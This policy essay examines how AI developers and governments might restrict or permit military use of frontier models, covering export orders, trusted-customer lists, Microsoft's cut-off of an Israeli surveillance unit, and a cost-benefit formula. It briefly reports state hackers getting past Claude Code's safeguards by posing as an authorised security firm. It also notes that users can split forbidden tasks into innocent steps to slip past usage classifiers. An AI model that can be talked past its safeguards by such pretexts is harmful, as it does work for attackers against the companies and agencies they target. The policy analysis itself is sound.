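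Michael Aaron Cody makes a broader version of the argument in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). In British tests, GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview had completed the same attack more often. That difference weakens Cody's point, because a state attacker would care how often a model succeeds. The tests show that the bypass was a poor reason to withdraw Fable 5, but they do not show that any model on the open market matched an unrestricted Mythos 5.

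The order was also poorly suited to its stated problem. A trick that gets past a model's safeguards works for American criminals as well as foreign ones. A better safeguard is the natural remedy, and adding one ended the dispute. Nationality would be a more sensible test if the concern were an army's lawful use of the model, but nobody had publicly raised that concern.

Cody also compares the order with earlier failures. In the 1990s American officials treated strong encryption as a munition, but they moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's rules by 1996, once it was clear they could not contain published mathematics. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export-control group, agreed to control "intrusion software". The definition was so broad that it covered the tools security researchers use to test defences, and the Commerce Department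 withdrew its draft rule.

He concludes that chip controls can work because chips are heavy objects that few companies make, while a model is a file that someone can send in seconds. The ease of copying is a good reason not to expect much from a rule once a file has escaped, but it is also a strong argument for controlling the first transfer. Developers of closed models keep their weights secret, whereas an encryption formula was already public.

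### Allies and leverage

The order harmed allied defenders for longer than American ones. The first exemption went to American organisations, and at the end of June Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for Glasswing's international partners. Reuters reported in the Miami Herald that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. The 18-day shutdown may have done little lasting damage, but it would have been much worse in a war, and the allies could not have known in advance that it would be so short.

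Supporters of restriction can answer that this order was badly made and that a standing rule would have exempted allies from the start. They are probably right, but standing rules take time to write, and the US government has abandoned its main one in the past two years.

A more serious objection is that officials could use export controls as leverage. Commerce officials are supposed to restrict an item because it is dangerous in the wrong hands, but Michael proposed restricting it because its maker does not cooperate, which may have nothing to do with the item or the customer. Just Security noted speculation that the government had singled Anthropic out after its dispute with the Pentagon. The request to OpenAI is some evidence against that, since it shows the government was also cautious about a company on good terms with it, although Anthropic received an order rather than a request.

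A foreign ministry could then lose access to its model over a dispute it has no part in. If that happened during a conflict, other allies would have good reason to buy elsewhere, and the United States would lose some of the influence that export controls are meant to provide.

Meanwhile, BIS has done less of its ordinary work. S&P Global reports that, as of July, BIS had not added any organisation to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. BIS was also asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. Tracing front companies across Asia takes much longer than sending a letter to one American company, but it does more to keep AI away from hostile armies.

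### Four designs

Governments can restrict military access to AI in several ways. A blanket ban would forbid supply to any foreign armed force. Licences by country would allow supply to some countries and not others, as most export law does. Licences by use would depend on what the customer intends to do with the AI. A trusted-customer list would give named organisations access once officials or the developer had checked them.

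In one of the cases in the table, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a Chinese state-backed group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 companies and government bodies. By Anthropic's estimate, the model carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and people stepped in at only four to six points in each operation. The hackers got past the safeguards by posing as a security firm doing authorised tests.

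| Case | Blanket ban | By country | By use | Trusted list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO agencies look for flaws in their software | Stops it | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it if listed |
| NATO planners use AI for targeting | Stops it | Allows it | Can stop it | Allows it if listed |
| Chinese state hackers pose as a security firm | No effect | Stops it only if they reveal their location | Stops it only if monitoring finds the real use | Stops it if identity checks work |
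| A thief steals weights from an allied ministry | Prevents it, as there is no copy | Little effect | Little effect | Less likely if listing requires good security |
| Chinese military researchers adapt an open-weight Llama model | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The blanket ban has the worst balance of benefits and drawbacks. It stops the two NATO projects, which are the cases where the customer is identifiable and friendly, but misses hackers who don't disclose that they are military. Its one clear advantage is that it keeps model weights out of allied ministries, which a government could also achieve by banning only the transfer of weights.

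Export licences granted by country are cheap to run and easy to understand. They work better for chips, which have to be physically delivered, than for hosted models, whose users can hide their location. They also don't distinguish between acceptable and unacceptable actions by an approved army.

Licences that restrict how AI is used come closest to addressing what most people worry about. The Commerce Department already attaches such conditions to some advanced chips. Under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), exporters must comply with controls on military uses, their customers must screen out unauthorised remote users, and a third-party laboratory must test every shipment. Applicants must also list remote users connected to countries such as China, Russia and Iran. A similar licence for a hosted model could allow code review and exclude targeting. But the supplier would need to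 see enough of a defence ministry's work to notice a breach, and few armies would want to give a supplier that access on a classified network.

A trusted-customer list would have done the most to stop the hackers in the table, since they relied on a false identity. It also lets defenders start early, as the Glasswing partners did. The danger is in how officials choose the names. Lutnick made his exemptions by private letter, so an allied ministry had no published criteria to meet, and officials could use the same discretion to reward companies they liked.

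Mayer Brown suggests one way to reduce that discretion. Once BIS has worked out which technical abilities concern it, it could publish a threshold in the control list's temporary category for new technologies. The threshold would apply to OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic, and a ministry could find out whether a model would need a licence before signing a contract.

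## Judging military customers by regime, by alliance or by conduct

A list of trusted military customers could admit democracies, allies, or armed forces that use force lawfully. Japan qualifies under all three rules. The rules give different results for Turkey, an ally whose democracy has weakened; Israel, a democracy accused of unlawful attacks; and the United Arab Emirates, an authoritarian partner that hosts American data centres.

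### Which countries count as democracies

A supplier that wants to sell only to democracies can use a published rating. Freedom House, an American organisation, gives each country up to 4 points on each of 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties, then labels it Free, Partly Free or Not Free. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, combines the judgements of thousands of experts and sorts countries into four types. An electoral democracy has free and fair multiparty elections and scores above 0.5 on an index of electoral freedoms that runs from 0 to 1. A liberal democracy must also have effective courts and score above 0.8 on an index of civil liberties and limits on the government. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections that fall short of the standard for an electoral democracy, and a closed autocracy has no multiparty elections for its leader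 or its legislature.

The ratings below come from the 2025 editions, which cover 2024.

| Country | Freedom House | V-Dem | Formal tie to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 96, Free | Liberal democracy | Defence treaty |
| South Korea | 81, Free | Electoral democracy | Defence treaty |
| Israel | 73, Free | Electoral democracy | Major non-NATO ally |
| Hungary | 65, Partly Free | Electoral autocracy | NATO |
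| India | 63, Partly Free | Electoral autocracy | Defence partner |
| Turkey | 33, Not Free | Electoral autocracy | NATO |
| Qatar | 25, Not Free | Closed autocracy | Major non-NATO ally |
| United Arab Emirates | 18, Not Free | Closed autocracy | Defence partner |

A supplier that required a Freedom House score of at least 80 could sell to only Japan and South Korea among the countries considered here. Lowering the minimum to 70 would add Israel, and lowering it to 60 would also add Hungary and India. Worldwide, V-Dem counted 29 liberal democracies and 59 electoral ones, so a supplier that requires liberal democracy has about a third as many possible customers as one that accepts both. Hungary would pass a rule excluding countries that Freedom House rates Not Free, but fail one excluding countries that V-Dem classes as autocracies.

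The ratings also lag behind events, so those for 2024 cannot reflect Hungary's April 2026 election. A lower rating does not always mean that a country's safeguards have failed. V-Dem classed South Korea as an electoral democracy for the year in which its president declared martial law, but parliament voted the decree down within hours and the Constitutional Court later removed him from office. A supplier worried about a coup might find that response more reassuring than a high score for a country whose institutions have never faced such a test.

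The most serious problem is that these ratings measure how a government treats the people it rules at home, which is a poor guide to how its army treats anyone else. Freedom House rates the West Bank and Gaza separately from Israel, as Not Free, so Israel's score of 73 leaves out the people its armed forces are most likely to watch or attack.

A rating also describes a country as it was before it received the AI. Just Security's *Is AI the Right Sword for Democracy?* argues that unpredictable military AI could weaken the accountability that distinguishes a democracy's armed forces, and that secrecy about its use conflicts with democratic openness. If so, even a highly rated customer needs checks after the sale.

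### Allies and lawful users of force

A customer's alliances show which side it will probably fight on, whereas a rating of its regime does not. Turkey has belonged to NATO since 1952, but in March 2025 its authorities jailed the mayor of Istanbul, the president's main rival. A supplier that sells only to democracies would turn Turkey down, but one that works with NATO's common institutions, as OpenAI does, can hardly exclude it, because Turkish officers serve in them.

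Treaty allies can still endanger a supplier's technology. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme because Turkey had bought a Russian air-defence system that might have helped Russia learn how to detect the aircraft.

A rule based on alliance also has to define "ally". The United States has named about 20 countries major non-NATO allies, a status that makes it easier for them to buy American arms but doesn't commit the United States to defend them. Counting only treaty allies would exclude Israel, while counting every country with this status would include Qatar and Egypt.

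The United Arab Emirates fails both versions of this test, as well as the democracy test, but American companies have other reasons to stay on good terms with it. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. The government controls the site's land, power and police, so a company that refused to supply its army might worry about its own equipment. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) warns that a similar project, Microsoft's data centre in Saudi Arabia, may facilitate serious human rights violations. A 2025 shareholder proposal asking Microsoft to assess that risk won more than 27 percent of the vote.

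Judging a customer by conduct means looking at how it uses force and whom it arms. UN experts have said there are credible accusations that the Emirates armed the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese paramilitary group that the US government has accused of genocide. The Emirates denies arming the group. In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and its former defence minister for alleged war crimes in Gaza. Israel rejects the charges and the court's jurisdiction.

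Judging customers by conduct addresses most directly what people fear from military AI, but it is the hardest test to apply. Courts take years, governments dispute the evidence, and a supplier has to decide before the facts are settled. Japan passes, but its army has fought no recent war and so has no record to judge, which makes the pass weaker evidence than it seems of how that army would behave in one.

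Ariga (2026), in *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart*, suggests that countries that share chips and AI supply chains could make access depend on common standards for audits, testing, documentation and incident reports. A supplier could then check how an army manages AI before the army uses the supplier's AI in a war. But fewer states now agree on even general principles. In 2026, only 35 of the 85 states at a summit on responsible military AI signed its declaration, while more than 60 had endorsed each of the two previous declarations.

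### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft, an American company, has already judged a foreign military customer by its conduct. In late 2021 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, met Yossi Sariel, the commander of Israel's surveillance agency, Unit 8200. *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reports that Sariel won Nadella's support for his plan to move large amounts of intelligence material to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

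*Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) summarises reporting by the Guardian and the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine. From 2022, Unit 8200 reportedly used Azure to store intercepted phone calls between Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Intelligence sources said the unit turned to Microsoft because its own systems could not handle so many calls. By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, enough for about 200 million hours of audio at 128 kilobits a second.

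Microsoft's first review missed this. In May 2025, after employees and the public raised concerns, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees, hired an outside firm and found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people or had broken its terms. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the defence ministry did on other companies' clouds. Those limits don't explain why the review missed the calls, which were on Microsoft's own servers. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* offers one explanation, that "those who knew most told the least".

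The Guardian published its investigation on 6 August 2025. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. The investigators examined Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, emails and internal messages, but not the ministry's files, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. The records showed that the ministry had used AI services as well as Azure storage in the Netherlands, which supported parts of the Guardian's report.

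On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, he wrote that Microsoft did not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians and had applied this principle in every country for more than two decades. He also thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. In *Microsoft terminates Israeli military's access to technology*, Davies and Abraham (2025) called the decision the first known case of an American technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military since the Gaza war began.

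The decision probably did more to move the surveillance than to end it. According to Davies and Abraham, the unit appears to have moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the August report and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. The Israeli military did not respond on the record at the time. Unnamed military officials told Israeli newspapers that the unit had backed up the data and that the cut-off did not damage its "operational capabilities".

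A document from Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, casts some doubt on that. The Yeshiva World's *Microsoft Cloud Restrictions Complicate U.S. Case Against October 7 Suspect* covers the U.S. prosecution of a Gaza man accused of joining the Hamas attack of October 2023. Shin Bet had given the FBI six recordings of the man's calls. According to the document, Israeli authorities have not been able to open the originals since September 2025 because Microsoft blocked the service that held them. The defendant has asked the court to block authentication of the copies, and no ruling had been reported by mid-October.

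#### Later developments

In spring 2026 Microsoft sent investigators to Israel. The head of its Israeli sales office then left, along with several managers in its governance department. According to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, the company suspected that the office had not been open with headquarters about how the defence ministry used Microsoft's systems. Microsoft also worried about European law, because some of the servers were in Europe.

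The ministry's contract is up for renewal at the end of 2026. Globes expected the new contract to be smaller because defence units had already moved a significant part of their cloud work to Amazon and Google. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* presented the affair as a harmful consequence of the Israeli defence establishment's reliance on foreign cloud companies.

Amazon and Google may have less power to refuse. They hold Israel's main government cloud contract, Project Nimbus. According to leaked Israeli finance ministry documents reported by The Wire, the contract bars both companies from restricting how Israel uses their products, even if Israel breaks their terms of service. A Google spokesperson, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, said the company's terms of service and acceptable use policy do govern the contract. If the leaked documents are accurate,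 a buyer with enough bargaining power can impose conditions on the seller.

In a May 2026 letter, the digital rights group EFF, Amnesty International and others asked Microsoft to go further by publishing its findings and suspending business tied to serious abuses. Amnesty had already pointed out that Microsoft still supplied the defence ministry with other products, including for security and military purposes.

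In its final report of June 2026, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft confirmed the earlier findings and promised five improvements. These include stricter reviews before national security contracts, periodic checks on how a customer's work has changed, and an anonymous channel for employees to report concerns. Investor Advocates for Social Justice objects that Microsoft set no deadlines, offered no remedy to those harmed, and did not establish whether the calls had helped the army choose targets. It also cites at least 635 active subscriptions held by the Israeli military. On 8 December 2026, shareholders will vote on a proposal asking Microsoft to report on whether its checks work. A similar proposal won over 26 percent of the vote in 2025.

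Israel would have passed a democracy test under most cutoffs and is a close American partner, so only a rule about conduct gave Microsoft a reason to act. Microsoft could have stopped the surveillance at any time in the roughly three years before journalists alerted it to the breach. Hosting let the company close the account quickly, but because it had promised not to look inside, it relied on others to find the breach.

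### Duties under the law of war

Governments already have duties when they arm others. The main ones bind states, and they fit AI services badly.

| Rule | Who has the duty | AI software | Private sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms Trade Treaty | Member states | Only as part of a listed weapon | Yes, through export licences |
| Duty to ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions | All states | Yes, on the broad reading | Only through the state |
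| Leahy law | US State and Defense departments | Yes, as part of American assistance | No |

The Arms Trade Treaty took effect in 2014 and has more than 110 members. The United States signed it but never ratified it. A member may not approve an arms transfer if it knows that the recipient would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. In other cases, the member must assess the risk of serious violations and refuse the transfer if that risk remains "overriding" after any steps to reduce it. The treaty covers eight categories of weapon, from tanks to small arms, along with their ammunition and parts. Guidance software inside a missile might count as a part, but a hosted chatbot would not.

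Courts can give such rules some force. In February 2024 a Dutch appeals court ordered the government to stop exporting F-35 parts to Israel because of a clear risk of serious violations in Gaza. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in October 2025 that the decision belonged to the government, but told it to reassess the licence and left exports suspended in the meantime. Nobody could bring the same case over an AI service that needs no export licence.

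The Geneva Conventions are broader. In their first article, states promise "to respect and to ensure respect" for the conventions in all circumstances. The International Committee of the Red Cross reads this as a duty not to help another country violate them and to do what is reasonable to prevent violations. On that reading, the duty covers any form of help, so supplying intelligence software could breach it just as supplying artillery shells could. The US government denies that it has a general legal duty to prevent violations by others.

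None of this directly obliges a company to do anything, but its executives can be criminally liable. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Iraq chemicals that Saddam Hussein's government turned into mustard gas. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted him of complicity in war crimes. Prosecutors in such cases usually have to show what the seller knew. This gives an AI supplier a reason not to monitor its military customers, because what it learns may make it liable if it keeps supplying them. Beyond criminal law, companies mostly follow voluntary standards, such as the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which Microsoft cites.

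The Leahy law is the American rule closest to a conduct test. It forbids the State and Defense departments to assist a unit of a foreign security force if they have credible information that the unit committed a gross violation of human rights. In practice, the departments look for torture, extrajudicial killing, enforced disappearance and rape. Assistance can resume if the foreign government deals with those responsible.

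Judging units is more precise than judging countries, and Microsoft took a similar approach when it disabled one unit's services and kept the rest. But the Leahy law does not cover what a customer buys with its own money, so it would not apply to an ordinary commercial AI contract. Surveillance alone would probably not count as a gross violation under the law. The law also works only if officials are willing to use it. In 2024 the State Department found that five Israeli units had committed gross violations before the Gaza war, but it cut off none of them because it concluded that Israel had dealt with the cases.

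### Enforcing limits on use

Since the law leaves most of this to contracts, a supplier needs a way to check whether a customer is keeping its promises. If the supplier hosts the model, it can run classifiers on the prompts and answers, log the customer's activity, and have security-cleared staff read whatever the classifiers flag.

Classifiers, human review and logs depend on one another. Suppose a ministry sends a million prompts a month and 100 of them break the rules. A classifier that catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else would flag 90 violations and about 10,000 harmless prompts. Staff would have to read more than 100 flagged prompts for every real violation. They could understand many of these only by reading earlier requests, so they would also need the logs. A user can also split a forbidden task into steps that each look innocent.

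OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War has most of these elements. Its published description mentions classifiers and cleared staff but not logs. The company claims this lets it "independently verify" that the department respects three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It can verify only part of this, because a classifier can detect a request to rank targets but not whether an officer checks the ranking before ordering a strike.

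The contract restricts less than the three limits suggest. The department may not use the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the clause has no effect where no such rule applies. Under language added on 2 March 2026, the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. This closes a gap that had worried Anthropic by covering personal data the government buys from brokers. But it might not cover Americans whose messages the department collects while spying on foreigners, because the department isn't deliberately targeting those Americans.

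Limits on who can use the service may be the easiest to enforce. Under the same update, intelligence agencies such as the NSA cannot use the service without a new agreement. OpenAI can enforce that by not giving them accounts, which doesn't require judging individual prompts.

In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) reports obtaining a contract document in which the department requested a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the document was a draft, that the company rejected the clause, and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed to Biddle that the document was the signed version, then hours later told him to disregard that. If even the government's lawyer was unsure which terms applied, outsiders have little chance of checking whether a supplier enforces them.

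#### On a foreign ministry's own classified network

A foreign ministry that ran the same model on its own classified network would remove or weaken most of these safeguards.

| Safeguard | OpenAI's American contract | Ally's own classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | OpenAI's cloud deployment only | Lost |
| Refusals trained into the model | Kept | Kept unless the ministry retrains the model |
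| Classifiers | OpenAI runs and updates them | Could run, but the ministry controls them |
| Logs | Not mentioned | The ministry would hold them |
| Cleared staff | OpenAI engineers and safety researchers | Only with the ministry's consent |
| Contract | Refers to American law and policy | Kept, but needs the ally's law |
| Termination | OpenAI can end the service | Ends updates and support, not use |

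Cleared staff look like the best replacement for hosting, because a person can work inside a closed network. But OpenAI's employees hold American clearances, and an ally would probably insist on its own citizens, who would be bound to keep its secrets and might not tell OpenAI how its systems were used. Microsoft's headquarters came to suspect that its Israeli office had not told it how the ministry used Microsoft's systems, and the company is now reviewing how it handles security clearances outside the United States.

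The logs could stay useful if someone other than the ministry read them. In some democracies, a parliamentary intelligence committee or a data protection authority already has the legal right to inspect secret files. The supplier could require tamper-evident logs and an annual statement from that body, without seeing any prompts itself. This would be a practical reason to prefer democratic customers, and it fits Anthropic's published criterion, which concerns oversight of the particular agency rather than the country's overall rating.

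The supplier could also encrypt the weights so that they run only on approved chips, with a key that expires unless the supplier renews it. That would restore its power to end the service, still without revealing any prompts. But it would also give the supplier, and indirectly Washington, a way to disable the ally's system in a war, which a ministry might well refuse to accept after the Starshield restrictions of October 2026.

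### Elected governments and private refusals

Opponents of such limits argue that a company should not overrule an elected government. The Pentagon made this argument against Anthropic. It is in some ways stronger when the customer is a foreign government, because Israeli voters, unlike American voters, cannot change the laws that govern Microsoft.

Smith answered that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and decides, like any company, what to offer its customers. A government's right to govern does not entitle it to buy a particular company's product. This reply is stronger before a sale than after an army has moved its systems onto a supplier's servers, when withdrawal does damage that an initial refusal would not have done. The missing recordings in the American terrorism case are an example of such damage.

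Berger accepts that companies can be a useful check, because courts and internal watchdogs tend to defer to the security services, especially in wartime. But he doubts companies are well placed to judge which surveillance programmes are justified, and asks where a refusal should stop. If Microsoft objects to the surveillance and not just to the storage, it might have to consider whether the same unit should have Word or Windows. He recommends public rules about what customers may and may not do, and suggests that American lawmakers could consider whether the government should have a say.

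The appeal to elected government also has a weakness in this case, because Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank cannot vote in Israeli elections and so could not vote out the officials who ordered the surveillance. An army's foreign targets are nearly always in this position. An electoral mandate is a good reason to let a government decide how to defend its own voters, but a much weaker reason for a supplier to ignore what happens to other people.

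A supplier can reduce the harm of withdrawing its service by publishing its rules before the sale and giving the customer time to retrieve data. But a longer period also gives a customer that broke the rules more time to move its data elsewhere. Fifty days passed between the Guardian's report and Microsoft's cut-off, and the unit apparently needed only a few days to move its archive. A supplier could instead copy essential records to a neutral custodian, such as a court, and block access to everything else immediately.

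### Evidence from arms sales

Governments have attached conditions to the weapons they supply for decades, with discouraging results. In 1982 the United States stopped supplying Israel with cluster munitions after Israel used them in populated parts of Lebanon. It lifted the ban six years later. Israel used cluster munitions widely in Lebanon in 2006, and the State Department told Congress that Israel had probably broken its agreements with the United States.

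Customers can also buy elsewhere. After Egypt's army overthrew the elected president in 2013 and killed hundreds of protesters, the United States held back fighter jets, tanks and missiles. Egypt ordered 24 French Rafale fighters in February 2015. The next month President Obama released the American weapons, although repression had not eased.

Suspending military support has sometimes helped change a government's conduct. In September 1999, as militias backed by the Indonesian army destroyed much of East Timor, the United States suspended military ties and arms sales to Indonesia. Within days, Indonesia agreed to admit international peacekeepers. But it was also in a financial crisis, and international lenders were threatening to withhold money, so its decision can't be attributed to the arms cut-off alone.

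Statistical studies give little reason to think that military support gives suppliers influence over recipients. Patricia Sullivan, Brock Tessman and Xiaojun Li (2011) found that more American military aid generally went with less cooperation from recipients between 1990 and 2004. Oeindrila Dube and Suresh Naidu (2015) studied Colombia, where American aid came with human rights conditions. When aid rose, attacks by paramilitary groups increased more in places with army bases than elsewhere, perhaps because some soldiers passed resources to the paramilitaries.

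These studies measure the effects of aid, not of the conditions attached to it, and Colombia might have been worse without conditions. Suppliers also tend to impose conditions on customers they already distrust, which makes the conditions look less effective than they are. Nobody can count the attacks an army decided against because it feared losing its supplier.

Limits built into the equipment have a better record. In 2022 the United States altered the rocket launchers it gave Ukraine so that they could not fire long-range missiles, according to the Wall Street Journal. Washington did not have to rely on a promise, and Ukraine had few other sources. A supplier can limit a hosted model in a similar way, for instance by offering a version that reviews code but has no access to surveillance data. The customer's alternatives still matter. Egypt took more than a year to find a replacement for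 American jets, while Unit 8200 seems to have moved its archive within days.

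## What a belief in democratic leadership implies for a supply decision

Someone who believes that democracies should lead in AI still has to decide whether to supply a particular army. That belief supports supplying a democratic army only if they also believe that the sale helps the coalition more than it helps China, and that the army won't use the model in ways that defeat the purpose of leading.

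### How the premise pulls both ways

In *2028*, Anthropic asks policymakers to restrict Chinese laboratories' access to American models and to champion the export of those models to everyone else. These requests are consistent in principle, but they can conflict when the customer is an allied defence ministry, because the sale is worth winning but China might take the model from the ministry.

Anthropic expects that "the lead strengthens the coalition, the coalition strengthens the lead". This is most plausible for countries such as the Netherlands and Japan, which might be less willing to enforce chip controls if the United States refused them the models those controls protect. Supplying Portugal would do much less for the lead.

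The US government has used the same premise to keep allies out. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the administration was blocking allies from the world's most powerful models while it tried to win the AI race. One possible reason, given in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), is that bringing allies into a joint AI project could make espionage or sabotage more likely to succeed. The paper suggests copying the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies have limited access and the United States gets the most advanced capabilities first. The project's computers would stay in the United States under American guard.

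Refusing to supply allies also has a downside, because they may build their own systems. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal for years, and even after it stopped in 2000, it could still deny the service in a crisis. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that this possibility alone drove Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. If Europe built a frontier AI laboratory for the same reason, someone who wants democracies to lead would lose nothing, unless they wanted America in particular to lead.

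### A simple comparison

A supplier can weigh these considerations by asking whether

*S* + *R* > *p* × *L* + *q* × *H*.

Each term measures the difference between supplying the model and refusing. A rival supplier here means one based in an authoritarian state, usually China.

| Term | Meaning | If a Chinese supplier would step in | If another American developer would step in |
|---|---|---|---|
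| *S* | Gain in allied security | Smaller | Close to zero |
| *R* | Value of keeping the customer from a rival supplier | Positive | Zero |
| *p* × *L* | Added chance of leakage times the lead lost | Much the same | Close to zero |
| *q* × *H* | Chance of misuse times the harm | Smaller | Close to zero |

The last column shows why one company's refusal may achieve little. If an equally good American model replaces the refused one, the customer gets the same benefit and can do the same harm, and someone could still steal a similar model.

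The leakage term is only the risk that the sale adds. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, AI companies are generally thought to reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, and no company can currently rule out theft by a capable state. Suppose China has a 30 percent chance of stealing a model from its developer, and a separate 10 percent chance of stealing a ministry's copy. The copy adds risk only if theft from the developer fails, so the sale adds 0.7 × 10 = 7 percentage points. Hosted access also carries some risk because, as CNAS (2026) points out, distillation gets around the measures that protect weights.

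A stolen model brings China only to the level of that model, so a theft can hardly erase more than the current lead of four to nine months. The loss also shrinks over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND framework, holds that the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it, so a leak mostly gives China sooner what it would have developed later. A supplier can reduce the loss further by delivering an older model.

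### Whether someone else would really supply it

In 2014 Hong Kong's police used British-made tear gas on pro-democracy protesters. Philip Hammond, then Britain's foreign secretary, called its origin "a rather immaterial point", since the police could have bought the gas from the United States. *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, by the philosopher Christensen, calls this the inconsequence argument, which holds that a sale is permissible if the victims would have been no better off without it.

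Christensen argues that the existence of other sellers is not enough to show that a sale makes no difference. The seller must also know how much the customer wants and when, whether the others can deliver it, what they charge, and whether their governments might revoke the licences. A cheaper offer can do harm even when others sell the same thing, because the customer can spend the savings on more weapons. Christensen would also presume that a sale makes a difference, because customers usually choose a supplier for some advantage. That applies well to frontier AI, since a ministry that asks for the best American model presumably thinks the alternatives are worse.

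The historical evidence is mixed on whether countries that are refused arms turn to rival suppliers. Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) finds that Pakistan bought more Chinese arms when the United States suspended supplies, though for decades these were less advanced than the American ones. Turkey mostly bought from other NATO countries. After losing access to the F-35, it pressed Washington for more F-16s because its bases, training and maintenance were built around them. But an earlier American embargo, from 1975 to 1978, led Turkey to develop its own arms industry.

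Switching AI models is easier than switching fighter jets, and alternatives appear quickly. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the June 2026 order shut down Anthropic's models, as R Street Institute's *Model Panic* notes. A substitute was therefore available, though this doesn't show that any army adopted it. Allies seem unlikely to switch to Chinese models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index in which about 70 percent of national AI projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

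An unreliable supplier also gets less of *R*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself* argues that allies will not adopt American models if Washington keeps restricting access.

### Three requests

The numbers below are invented, and other people would choose different ones. They are in points, and this supporter of democratic leadership values a month of lead over China at 10 points.

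| | Hosted cyber defence for a NATO member | Targeting support on the private network of a democracy at war | Model weights for an authoritarian partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in allied security | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Keeping the customer from a rival | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| Leakage | 2% × 10 = 0.2 | 10% × 40 = 4 | 30% × 60 = 18 |
| Misuse | 2% × 40 = 0.8 | 15% × 160 = 24 | 40% × 100 = 40 |
| For and against | 11 against 1 | 32 against 28 | 30 against 58 |
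| Decision | Supply | Supply, narrowly | Refuse |

#### Cyber defence

The NATO member's request is easy to approve. Even if a leak were certain, the expected harm would rise only to 10.8, which would not reverse the decision. The chance of misuse would have to rise from 2 percent to more than 27 percent to do that.

The security gain decides this case, since without it the two sides are equal at 1 point each. British and American tests that Woodward and Rogoyski describe give good reason to think the gain is real. The open-weight Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. A defender with one of those closed models can look for weaknesses that most attackers would still miss. But Woodward and Rogoyski warn that AI may be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. An ally without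 enough engineers to install the fixes would gain little from finding more flaws.

#### Targeting support

The wartime request is too close to call. The decision changes if the security gain falls from 30 points to below 26, or if the chance of misuse rises from 15 percent to above 17.5 percent, and nobody can estimate either number that precisely. The chance of leakage matters less, since it would have to double to change the decision.

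A stronger belief in democratic leadership can make this sale less attractive. If a month of lead is worth 20 points instead of 10, the loss from leakage is 8 points, and the points for and against the sale are equal at 32. The supporter could reply that a victory for the customer would also strengthen the coalition, but that argument requires a higher estimate of the security gain, and the supporter should be able to explain how the victory would produce it.

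The comparison also leaves out unintended harm. CNAS (2026) warns of military AI that an enemy has compromised or that pursues the wrong objective. If there is a 5 percent chance that such a failure causes 160 points of harm, the expected harm rises by 8 points, to 36, and the supplier should refuse.

The chance of misuse is the most useful number to work on because the supplier can change it through the terms of the sale. Suppose the customer agrees to have its own military lawyers review every proposed strike and a parliamentary committee inspect the logs. If these terms cut the chance of misuse to 8 percent, the expected harm falls to about 17 points, or about 25 with the risk of failure included. Either way, the supplier can approve the sale with some margin.

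#### Weights for an authoritarian partner

The supplier should refuse the authoritarian partner even if leakage is impossible, because the risk of misuse alone subtracts 40 points and the benefits add only 30. With the risk of leakage included, the decision would reverse if the chance of misuse fell from 40 percent to below 12, or if the value of keeping the partner from China rose from 20 points to above 48.

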